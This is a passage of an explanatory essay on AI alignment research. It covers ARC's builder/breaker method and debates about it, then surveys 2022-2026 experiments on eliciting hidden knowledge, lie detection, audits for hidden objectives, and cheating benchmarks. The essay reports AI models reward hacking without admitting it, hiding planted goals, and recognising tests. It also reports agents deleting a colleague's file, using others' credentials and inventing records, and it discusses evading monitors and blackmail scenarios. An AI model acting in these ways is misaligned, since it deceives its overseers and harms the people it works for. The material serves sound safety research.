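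Another suggestion was to judge systems by a high percentile, as a compromise between the average and the worst case. Website engineers already do this, for example by tracking the delay that 99.9 percent of requests stay under. But alignment researchers would still have to know which situations a system will meet.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Suppose they have three, each of which misses 10 percent of dangerous plans. If the misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of dangerous plans get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the safeguards always miss the same plans, 10 percent get past all three, the same as with one safeguard.

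Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of dangerous plans that get past every safeguard for the same reason, such as being too clever for any human to recognise. For all other plans, let each safeguard miss independently at a rate r. Each one still misses 10 percent overall, so

c + (1 − c)r = 0.1,

and the chance that all three miss a plan is c + (1 − c)r³.

| Plans that defeat every safeguard for a shared reason (c) | All three safeguards miss | All four miss, if developers add another |
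| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 2% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even if only 1 percent of plans can get past every safeguard through a shared weakness, three safeguards are about ten times as likely to fail together as three independent ones, and adding a fourth hardly helps. No number of similar safeguards can bring the risk below that 1 percent.

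Every row of this table fails ARC's rule, because in each one some dangerous plan gets through. But a developer would care a great deal about the difference between 0.1 percent and 10 percent. The breaker's stories are still useful to someone who rejects the rule, since a story that defeats several safeguards at once suggests what might make c large.

Holden Karnofsky, who had entered ARC's contest while on its board, defended plans that merely *could* work. He thought people had a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of alignment stopped growing and produced no more surprising insights. He argued that an AI trained on huge amounts of human text might learn the idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, and that a little reinforcement learning might get it to act on that idea.

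Karnofsky also listed safeguards that needed no breakthrough. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, with people checking a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could also search hard for inputs that make a model misbehave. He expected readers to think of ways these safeguards could fail, but he didn't think this showed that they would. He pointed out that a bed net with gaping holes can still help protect the person under it from malaria.

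He also challenged the assumption that progress depends almost entirely on brilliant new ideas. He thought it would be a strange assumption for almost any goal, and suspected that it suited people who would rather do intellectual work than deal with things like public relations. In his view, luck and many small improvements could matter too.

He was optimistic partly because developers at the time trained models on lots of human text with very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this balance would get worse. By 2026, a critic in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* was describing most existing alignment methods as just more reinforcement learning and adjusting rewards by hand.

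Christiano's reply to plans like Karnofsky's is that the safeguards may all fail for the same few reasons. He sorts most current alignment research into three groups:

- **Shaping what models learn.** Researchers adjust training so that models are more likely to behave well in new situations. These methods could all fail if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up.
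- **Preventing malicious behaviour.** Researchers monitor models or limit what they can do. These methods could all fail once people can't recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out, because they can't tell whether an AI assistant is reporting a real threat or crying wolf.
- **Detecting misalignment.** Better tests could reveal a problem, but developers would still need a way to fix it. If they only had methods from the other two groups, those might already have stopped working.

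This is why Christiano wants at least one method that doesn't depend on the same assumptions. He told a commenter that he mainly wants methods that would work even if competitive training always produced models that game it. He said other approaches rely on developers being able to adjust training to change what a model learns without losing much performance.

The critic doubted that Christiano's groups described what companies do. They thought most alignment work consists of building training tasks loosely related to good behaviour. They also thought that models from different companies had caused recent cybersecurity incidents at about the same rate, even though their developers approached alignment very differently. If so, the similar rates would fit Christiano's worry that different methods share weaknesses, but the claim was one person's impression rather than a measurement.

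The argument from correlation is a good reason to fund some research that doesn't share those weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to reject everything else. Christiano doesn't use it to reject other work. He calls current alignment research "great work", thinks many people should do it, and believes it would gain time even if it eventually stopped working. Karnofsky counted the kind of solution ARC was looking for among the things that could help.

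### A version of the game for probabilities

In September 2022, Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a gentler version of the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. "Deconfusion" is MIRI's name for research that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", in the words of the LessWrong page *Deconfusion*.

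Demski thought of the builder and breaker as partners, with the builder trying not to miss a good plan and the breaker trying not to accept a bad one. He also thought that outsiders often mistake the breaker's stories for predictions. For example, alignment researchers can sound certain that an AI trained by reinforcement learning will seize control of its own reward signal (wireheading). The breaker is only claiming that rewards can't rule this out.

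Demski's version lets the builder claim that failure is unlikely rather than impossible, as long as they state the assumptions behind the claim. A counterexample then matters if it makes an assumption less probable than the argument requires. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if human survival depends on it. With a billion coins, the chance is small enough to ignore. Demski added that one unlikely counterexample may suggest many others like it, which together could be too likely to dismiss.

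He also suggested counting how many assumptions can fail before a safety case collapses. Suppose there are three independent assumptions, each with a 90 percent chance of being true. An argument that needs two of them holds 81 percent of the time. If the builder has three arguments, each using a different pair of assumptions, at least one argument survives unless two or more assumptions are false. The chance of that is

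0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1,

or 97.2 percent. This gives the builder some credit for partial protection, which ARC's rule doesn't. Demski warned that people could inflate the count by accepting weak arguments, and the gain also disappears if the assumptions tend to fail together.

### The exchange with Alex Turner

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected that the builder-breaker game encourages people to treat one speculative danger after another as settled. He argued that they then explore only "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may lose touch with the real problem.

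Turner's example was an AI that first learns by imitating people and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker might say that the AI will learn to care about the reward instead of the diamond. Turner suspected that the AI wouldn't yet have a detailed idea of its own training. If the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, the AI might never come to care about the training process. He admitted that this could be wrong, but he wanted researchers to ask which training conditions would make it true. In his experience, they tended instead to conclude that basic reinforcement learning wouldn't work and to look for something more complicated.

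Turner distinguished between choosing a plan to use tomorrow and deciding which ideas to study. Someone who has to act tomorrow should take every remaining doubt into account, but someone who still has time can run experiments to reduce the doubt. Without those experiments, they might abandon a good idea because of something they could have checked. He suggested locating the concepts inside a trained model and watching which ones reinforcement learning strengthened.

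Demski replied that the builder could make the same argument as Turner, and could also test a disputed assumption. He admitted to a bias against such experiments, though, because he didn't see how to apply their results with confidence to much more capable systems. He thought researchers might be using the method badly if they never returned to ideas they had rejected. Turner agreed that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and that most of his point was about settling disputes with experiments.

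Demski and Turner still disagreed about the diamond. Demski thought that a large enough network might contain, by chance, a small part that already modelled the training process. Training would then have to favour the part that cared about diamonds over the part that cared about rewards. Turner expected training to strengthen simple features first, and those features to shape what the network learned later. He thought the AI might eventually understand its training and perhaps deceive people, but wouldn't do either at first.

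Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out models of the training process would largely settle his concern about deceptive models. But the simplest program that fits a lot of data about our universe might well model the universe, including the training process. Turner pointed out that Demski's worry applied to any training signal, even a perfect one. He acknowledged that this didn't make the argument wrong but doubted that Demski believed the conclusion.

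Demski's replies defend his own version of the game better than they defend ARC's. The builder in the vault game can't win by saying that a test case is unlikely, and an experiment on today's models can't show that the case is impossible, so Turner's objection still applies to ARC. If many researchers adopted Christiano's rule, promising ideas like Turner's might get little attention, even though Christiano doesn't ask others to drop the ideas he rejects.

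They also disagreed about how much likelihood should count. Demski had said that a plan relying on wireheading would be about as doomed as one relying on its absence, since the breaker could always describe the other case. Turner asked whether the two failures were really equally likely, though the worst-case standard doesn't require them to be.

### Who decides what is plausible

Turner and Demski's argument about the diamond also shows how two well-informed people can disagree about a failure story. They described the same training method and the same possible failure but had different expectations about how neural networks learn. Christiano's instruction to add more detail wouldn't necessarily help, because each could add details that fitted his own expectations.

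The problem gets worse with more breakers. Suppose a borderline story has a 30 percent chance of seeming plausible to any one breaker, and that breakers judge it independently. If a proposal is rejected whenever at least one breaker finds the story plausible, a single breaker has a 30 percent chance of rejecting it, while a group of ten has about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7^10).

The best defence is that the game makes disagreements more specific. In Demski's version, the builder writes down each assumption, so two people can argue about whether a network will model its training process rather than about whether the whole plan feels safe. He also thought it was a good sign if the breaker could find only a small technical flaw. That suggests the breaker finds the general idea plausible and needs a more exact version to judge it.

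Demski takes persistent arguments over words such as "agent", "optimisation" or "values" as a sign that the words need better definitions. He recommends trying to write down a complete plan for avoiding catastrophe and noting which terms need a precise meaning before the plan can go further. Such definitions might eventually make "plausible" less a matter of taste, but nobody had produced them when he wrote.

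### Whether the game asks too little

Other critics think the rule is too lenient. In the discussion under *My research methodology*, a commenter placed it third on a five-step scale of caution:

1. Accept a method if there is some story about how it works.
2. Look hard for failures, and accept the method if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Reject the method if anyone can think of a plausible failure.
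4. Reject it if anyone can think of a logically and physically possible failure.
5. Also require a written argument that it won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter called the last step **security mindset**, a term that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has promoted in alignment. Someone with this mindset needs a positive reason to believe a system is safe and isn't satisfied when nobody can think of an attack. Demski adds that the argument should rely on as few assumptions as possible, because each one is another way for the plan to fail.

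Christiano saw no need for a firm line between steps 3 and 4. He described step 5 as a much more distant goal that researchers would pursue with the same basic method, and he expected experiments to replace more of the theory as they got closer to it. This is a reasonable answer while every proposal has a known counterexample. It would matter much more if a proposal survived and a developer wanted to use it.

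Another complaint is about the game's starting assumptions. The vault game takes a trained predictor as given and, in some rounds, assumes that iterated amplification can provide honest AI assistants. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a discussion with Karnofsky that it may be very hard to build even roughly human-level AI without giving it ambitious goals of its own. If Soares is right, the assistants could be dangerous before they answer any questions. Karnofsky thought this was possible but disagreed with assuming it by default. ARC can reply that it was trying to isolate one difficulty, but a solution that needs honest assistants won't be complete until someone can build them.

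The researcher John Wentworth would start with concepts instead of training methods. Demski describes him as thinking that most alignment proposals fail because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Wentworth wants to find "true names", descriptions of what people care about that stay accurate however hard an AI optimises for them. On this view, the builder in the vault game is trying to train a model to tell the truth before anyone can define that well enough. He doesn't seem to object to the game itself, since *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk* mentions that he runs a similar exercise.

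Demski thought Wentworth's requirement was too restrictive, and gave the example of a **quantilizer**. This system chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction, q, of the actions that some trusted source might take. If the trusted source causes a catastrophe with probability ε, the quantilizer does so with probability at most

ε / q.

If the trusted source has a one-in-a-million risk, choosing from the top tenth of its actions gives a risk of at most one in 100,000. The guarantee gets weaker as q, the fraction of actions the system chooses from, gets smaller. The system does fail if people optimise too hard, but they can use the formula to work out how hard is safe. Developers would still need a safe enough source of actions, and a system that optimised so mildly might not be competitive.

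Demski also worried about working on one part of alignment in isolation. Researchers have names for many subproblems but no agreed plan for fitting the solutions together, so someone could solve one and find it didn't help. A commenter added that nobody had yet divided alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately. Ben Pace, who had recommended Christiano's account of his method to LessWrong readers, later said he preferred that account to the ELK report. He found the report less connected to the risk of catastrophe, with ten times the space given to a single idea.

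Christiano has said he spends a lot of his time looking for reasons why ARC's algorithms, and the larger plans they would fit into, might fail, so ARC doesn't test the pieces only in isolation. But the published game tests only one piece in detail, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the rest would work.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* took this complaint further in 2026 and doubted that anyone could find alignment by studying a model alone. Whether an employee has followed a manager's wishes, for example, depends on what the manager meant, whether they were mistaken, how circumstances changed and how the result affected other people. A complete description of the employee's brain wouldn't settle all of this. Similarly, researchers could have a complete explanation of a model's calculations and still not know which differences matter to people.

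Christiano's aim is narrower than the commenter's, because an AI can misunderstand a manager without deceiving anyone or trying to take over. He told another commenter that ARC's methods would never report that a model was "trying" to take over. They might instead estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated what the model had done. He thought reliable answers to questions like this would give ARC most of what it wants. But he conceded that these answers could miss a takeover that even an investigation wouldn't uncover, and that researchers would eventually have to do the philosophical work of defining what they want to know beyond what they can observe.

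## 2022 to 2026: experiments on methods the game had rejected

Other researchers went on testing methods that had failed against hypothetical counterexamples. Most of these methods train a model on questions people can check, in the hope that it will also be honest about questions they can't. The breaker had beaten this strategy in the first round of the vault game.

These methods are awkward to test because they are meant for situations in which nobody knows the answers, but the experimenters need the answers to judge the results. Researchers usually either give a model a secret that they already know or use a weak model in place of the human overseers. They then check whether the method finds the truth without their help.

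### The first tests

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth inside a model without using any correct answers. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. Then they trained a **probe**, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to give each statement a probability of being true. If p and q are the two probabilities, the probe had to make

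(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

as small as possible. The first part is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second part stops the probe from answering 50 percent every time. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers.

But the formula rewards any property that holds for exactly one of the two statements, and truth is only one such property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They also added the opinion of a character called Alice to a set of film reviews, and the probe tended to report what Alice thought instead of whether the review was positive. A probe that tracks somebody's opinion is close to a human simulator, but Alice's opinion was stated in the prompt,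 so the model didn't have to work out what an observer would believe.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then tested whether probes could still find the right answer. On a standard measure of how well a detector ranks true statements above false ones, the best probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts. That fell to 75 percent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The probe therefore recovered most of the models' latent knowledge. But the researchers had introduced the errors late in training, after the models had acquired that knowledge, and the truth might be harder to extract from a human simulator.

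At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak model in place of people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled the training data for GPT-4, mistakes included. The team scored the result as

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, a student with 84 percent has recovered 80 percent of the gap. GPT-4 recovered nearly that much on language tasks when the team also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent. The team warned that future models might find human errors much easier to imitate than GPT-4 found GPT-2's, which is the breaker's argument almost exactly.

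*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) most closely resembled the vault scenario. It contains four sets of text problems in which several measurements can all indicate success because something has interfered with them. Detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the four sets but fell well short of a perfect score.

How much should a good result reassure someone who believes the breaker? Suppose they give a method even odds of producing a human simulator in a very capable model, and think that such a flaw has a 10 percent chance of showing up in a small one. If an honest method always passes, a clean test lowers their estimate from 50 percent to

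(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5),

or about 47 percent. If they think the flaw would show up 80 percent of the time, the same test lowers it to about 17 percent. Many disagreements about these experiments come down to that one number, and none of the experiments measured it.

### Easy questions and harder datasets

Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the study in which RLHF taught models to mislead their judges, later worked on a training method that does not use judges. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) searches for a set of answers that a model rates as consistent with one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, it did about as well as training on correct answers. The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in the new method's training.

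They also gave it a task it should fail, in which the "right" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, an arbitrary preference. The method did no better than guessing. It can only bring out an idea that already stands out to the model, and nobody knows in advance whether the truth about a camera in a vault would stand out more than what people would believe about it.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Anthropic, 2026) took up this weakness. The researchers thought that earlier datasets were too easy. In those datasets, truth was usually the most prominent difference between the answers, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had a clear answer. They built new datasets that lacked one or another of these features and used them to test label-free methods and methods that train on easy questions before moving to hard ones.

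No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several methods helped only partly. These results are probably the best direct evidence against assuming that honesty will carry over by default.

A probe can fail on an unbalanced dataset because it was designed on the assumption that half the statements are true. That failure involves no human simulator, so it doesn't confirm the breaker's story. Researchers could fix it by correcting the assumed balance, but the correction wouldn't fix a reporter that imitates people.

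Methods of this kind also seem to have room to improve. In 2026, Anthropic built AI agents that proposed and tested ways of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and found that they outperformed human researchers. However, the agents had a score to improve, and they could tell when an idea had worked because the correct answers were known.

### Secrets that researchers planted

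In a more demanding test, reported in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked the user's gender, answered that it did not know. A second AI then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

The most effective tools were among the simplest. The researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reply, and the model often revealed the secret as it continued. This worked better than many ways of reading the model's internal activity when the model had only learned to deny the secret. It would probably be much less useful against a reporter that had never learned to put the truth into words.

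*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), also from Anthropic, hid a goal instead of a fact. One team trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models liked, even where users would not want it, and to hide this. Four other teams, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

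The comparison is useful, but the successful teams didn't rely only on what the model knew. The training data included documents about the tendencies of reward models, so searching the data was a good way to find the goal. This method is fair for a developer, who has the data. But its success is weaker evidence about ELK, because the vault's owners can't search a file for what the AI learned about transistors.

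In 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that researchers could compare auditing methods across many such behaviours. The models had learned not to confess when asked directly. An AI investigator did best with tools that helped it ask varied questions, while some tools that performed well in separate tests didn't help it find anything. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Stronger training against confession made the behaviour harder to find, so a method's success rate on one of these models is weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

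Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which nobody had to plant the secret. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, so the researchers could be confident that it knew the answers. When the questions came with a hint that the user meant harm, its accuracy dropped to 48.1 percent.

The researchers traced the drop to features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to particular ideas. Features that detect harm interacted with one linked to refusal, and together they drew the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised the number of correct answers from about 62 to about 120, which brought accuracy back up to 93 percent.

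This comes close to what the builder hopes for, since the right answers reappeared without retraining. But Anthropic had the answer key and could tell which intervention worked. The mechanism also seems rather different from lying, because a model that knew the right option and deliberately avoided it should have scored near zero, and this one scored about the same as a coin flip.

All of these secrets were things people can easily describe, such as a gender, a goal or the letter of an answer. The experiments therefore leave out the breaker's hardest case, in which the model's concepts don't match ours.

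### Teaching models to own up

Developers can train a model to volunteer the truth instead of trying to extract it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe an attempt to do this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. They added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and rewarded the model for following the cue even when it pointed to a wrong answer. Models usually follow such cues and then invent a different justification for their answer.

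The researchers first trained the model to mention a cue whenever it had influenced the answer. Then they let it learn to exploit cues and checked how often it did so without saying so, using cues that were not part of the honesty training. The paper behind the post, *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), gives these rates:

| Training before the model learned to exploit cues | Answers that followed a cue without admitting it |
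| --- | --- |
| None | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 99% |
| Training to admit to cues | 6% |

Honesty carried over to new cues by a large margin, while training the model to resist cues worked worse than doing nothing. But the researchers had written the cues and could check each admission. The new cues were also still cues in a prompt, so the test was a modest step from easy questions to hard ones.

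Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more general version in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, the model writes a separate confession listing any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits lowers the reward for its main answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases on average.

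The breaker can reply, as in the vault game, that once the grader misses something, a confession that matches the grader's beliefs gets at least as much reward as an honest one. The 4.4 percent figure can't settle whether this objection holds, because the tests cover only misbehaviour that someone could recognise. The researchers also say the failures to confess came mostly from confusion, with the model apparently unaware that it had done anything wrong.

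#### Lie detectors

Lie detection has produced some of the best results and one of the most instructive failures. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple examples of honest and dishonest statements, then tested it on more complicated deception, such as an AI concealing insider trading. The probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive replies when set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary chats.

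In the study by Wen and colleagues, a probe did little better than guessing on a model trained with ordinary RLHF. The breaker would say that the model knew its programs were wrong and the probe missed it. It's also possible that RLHF taught the model to write confusing programs because people approved of them, without the model ever working out that they were wrong. In that case, a better probe would fail too, because there was no hidden knowledge to find.

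To tell these explanations apart, researchers need separate evidence of what the model knows, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's perfect score without the hint. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), Anthropic tested a range of techniques on models built to be dishonest. The techniques that worked best for making the models honest were fairly simple: further training on general examples of not deceiving people, and prompts that asked for honesty. A technique that works without information about the particular lie is encouraging, because developers won't have that information.

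### Models that read other models

A language model that reads another model's internal activity can, in principle, answer any question about it, while a probe can be used to answer only one. *Activation Oracles* (2025), one of several such projects listed by Anthropic, trains a model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. The researchers trained this reader on activations from ordinary models, then tested it on models with facts or bad tendencies added later. Those additions did not appear in the text the models were processing. The reader matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks.

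The researchers had again planted the information themselves so that they could check the answers. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes **natural language autoencoders**, an Anthropic method that doesn't need anyone to know the truth during training. One model turns an activation into a written description. Another reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both models for making the rebuilt activation match the original.

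This closely resembles the contest proposals that ARC's breaker defeated with a hidden code, and the autoencoder's reward doesn't rule out such a code. But the autoencoder's descriptions read like sensible accounts of the model's thinking.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where an engineer plans to shut the model down and the model has material to blackmail him with. The model refused to blackmail him on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". Across 16 evaluations, the model rarely mentioned being tested in its written reasoning, but in ten of them the method found that it recognized a test more than 5 percent of the time.

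That finding could be important, because good behaviour in a test means less if the model recognises the test. But there was no independent record of what the model believed against which to check the description. The model that wrote the description is also a language model, and such a neat blackmail story might look like a test to it too. A plausible description could therefore come from the scenario, from the first model's thinking, or from both. There was no obvious sign of the hidden code, but a successful code would also look like a sensible description, so readability alone is weak evidence that the descriptions are true.

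The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that depend on written reasoning may therefore get worse as models improve, even if their results so far are good.

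### Whether good behaviour carries over

ELK concerns honest answers, but the same question arises for behaviour in general. Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need training in some situations to improve its conduct in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this at Anthropic with fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

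The obvious fix was to train it on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. This helped surprisingly little until the examples also explained *why* the assistant was refusing. The team then tried conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice:

| Training data | Amount of text | Misaligned actions in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
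| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant refuses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant refuses and reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations looked much less like the tests and involved no actions by the AI, but they matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as many tokens (words or parts of words). They also did better on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Their quality mattered too, because the misaligned share went back up to 19 percent when the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

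Training a model on documents about that statement and on fiction about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results count against the idea that alignment training only teaches a model to pass the tests it has seen. But in the same study, training directly on scenarios like the test did have this effect, reducing misbehaviour on the test but not on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes misalignment harder to detect while leaving most of it in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

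The researchers had designed the scenarios, so they knew which behaviour was wrong in each one. They also didn't intend their methods to stop reward hacking, and they don't claim that the tests would catch every way a model could go wrong.

Before the usual alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about how an AI should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on which documents they had read. This helps explain both results. The breaker had argued that the same training answers can fit two very different reporters, and in these experiments the same examples led to different dispositions. But the documents also gave developers a way to influence which disposition they got. The builder in the vault game had no comparable method, and it's unclear whether this one would work for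 a model whose concepts no human document describes.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey was gloomier about the same company's models, writing that alignment training often carries over poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carried over and others didn't. Developers could only tell which was which by testing on something other than what the models were trained on. Good results on today's models also needn't reassure anyone about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about the future.

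### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI safety tests, which it funds itself so that developers have no say in the results. One test measures reward hacking by AI agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

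OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

Someone applying the reliability standard can use these numbers to choose a model, work out how much checking it needs, and see whether the next version is better. Over 1,000 chances to cheat, the model with the lowest rate would cheat about eight times and the one with the highest about 628 times. If the chances are independent, even the best model has about a 55 percent probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances (1 − 0.992^100). That is why Gray Swan wants the rate very close to zero, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

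Developers can also try to improve a score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working by itself, improved the scores for all ten kinds of failure it tried to fix, without making the models less capable.

The worst-case standard would fail every one of these models, which would be little help to a company choosing an AI agent.

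Still, each figure is the rate for one set of temptations. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, where the cheating rates were 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 for Gemini and 78 for Grok. In a third test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated, and the highest rate among 13 models was 13.9 percent. The results are roughly consistent in showing that Claude models cheat less than many others, but not in how often to expect cheating. By the rule of three, even if a model never cheated in 125 runs, the fewest Gray Swan's design allows, its true rate in the same scenarios could still be about 2.4 percent.

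A good score on cheating also doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often hidden instructions in outside content can hijack a model. Fakti.bg lists two of Google's Gemini 4 models at just 2.3 and 2.5 percent on that test, although a different Gemini model had the worst cheating rate.

Experiments can partly test whether low-stakes cheating predicts anything worse. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks in which cheating does varying amounts of harm. After researchers trained a model to cheat where little was at stake, it cheated much more often where the harm was serious. Bad habits can therefore carry over as well as good ones, which supports Gray Swan's view that minor cheating is a warning. But deleting a colleague's file is very different from plotting against overseers, and a cheating rate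 can't show whether one leads to the other.

Models can also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that The Decoder describes, models acted covertly more often when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from their written reasoning, and less often when they added such thoughts. That suggests tests make models look better than they are. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the reverse in one study. Models that thought a lot about what a test required were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was a better guide to how the models ranked than to how often each one respected warnings.

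OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use. They change the task, see how the model responds and try again. This applies some of the breaker's approach to measurement, but the agents have to make a real model misbehave, while a breaker only has to describe how one could. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

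A search like this still finds only what the auditor can recognise. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can teach models to evade their monitors, a problem he said had been mainly theoretical until recently. If a model learns to do this well, its measured cheating rate will fall even if it cheats as often as before.

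## 2022 to 2026: ARC turns to targets it can measure

While other researchers tested whether models would answer honestly, ARC stopped trying to train an honest reporter directly. It began looking for explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer could use to predict that behaviour. From 2025 it could also measure its progress by comparing those predictions with random sampling.

### From honest answers to explanations

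ARC made this work public in November 2022 with **heuristic arguments**. Researchers making a heuristic argument start from the presumption of independence and correct their estimate whenever somebody points out a connection. For example, about 1 in 13.8 numbers near one million is prime. If N being prime had no bearing on N + 2, both would be prime about 1 time in 191. But every prime above 2 is odd, so N + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter, and further corrections bring it to about 1 in 145. The final estimate is very close to the real frequency, though none of this is a proof. ARC hoped to estimate the behaviour of neural networks in the same way.

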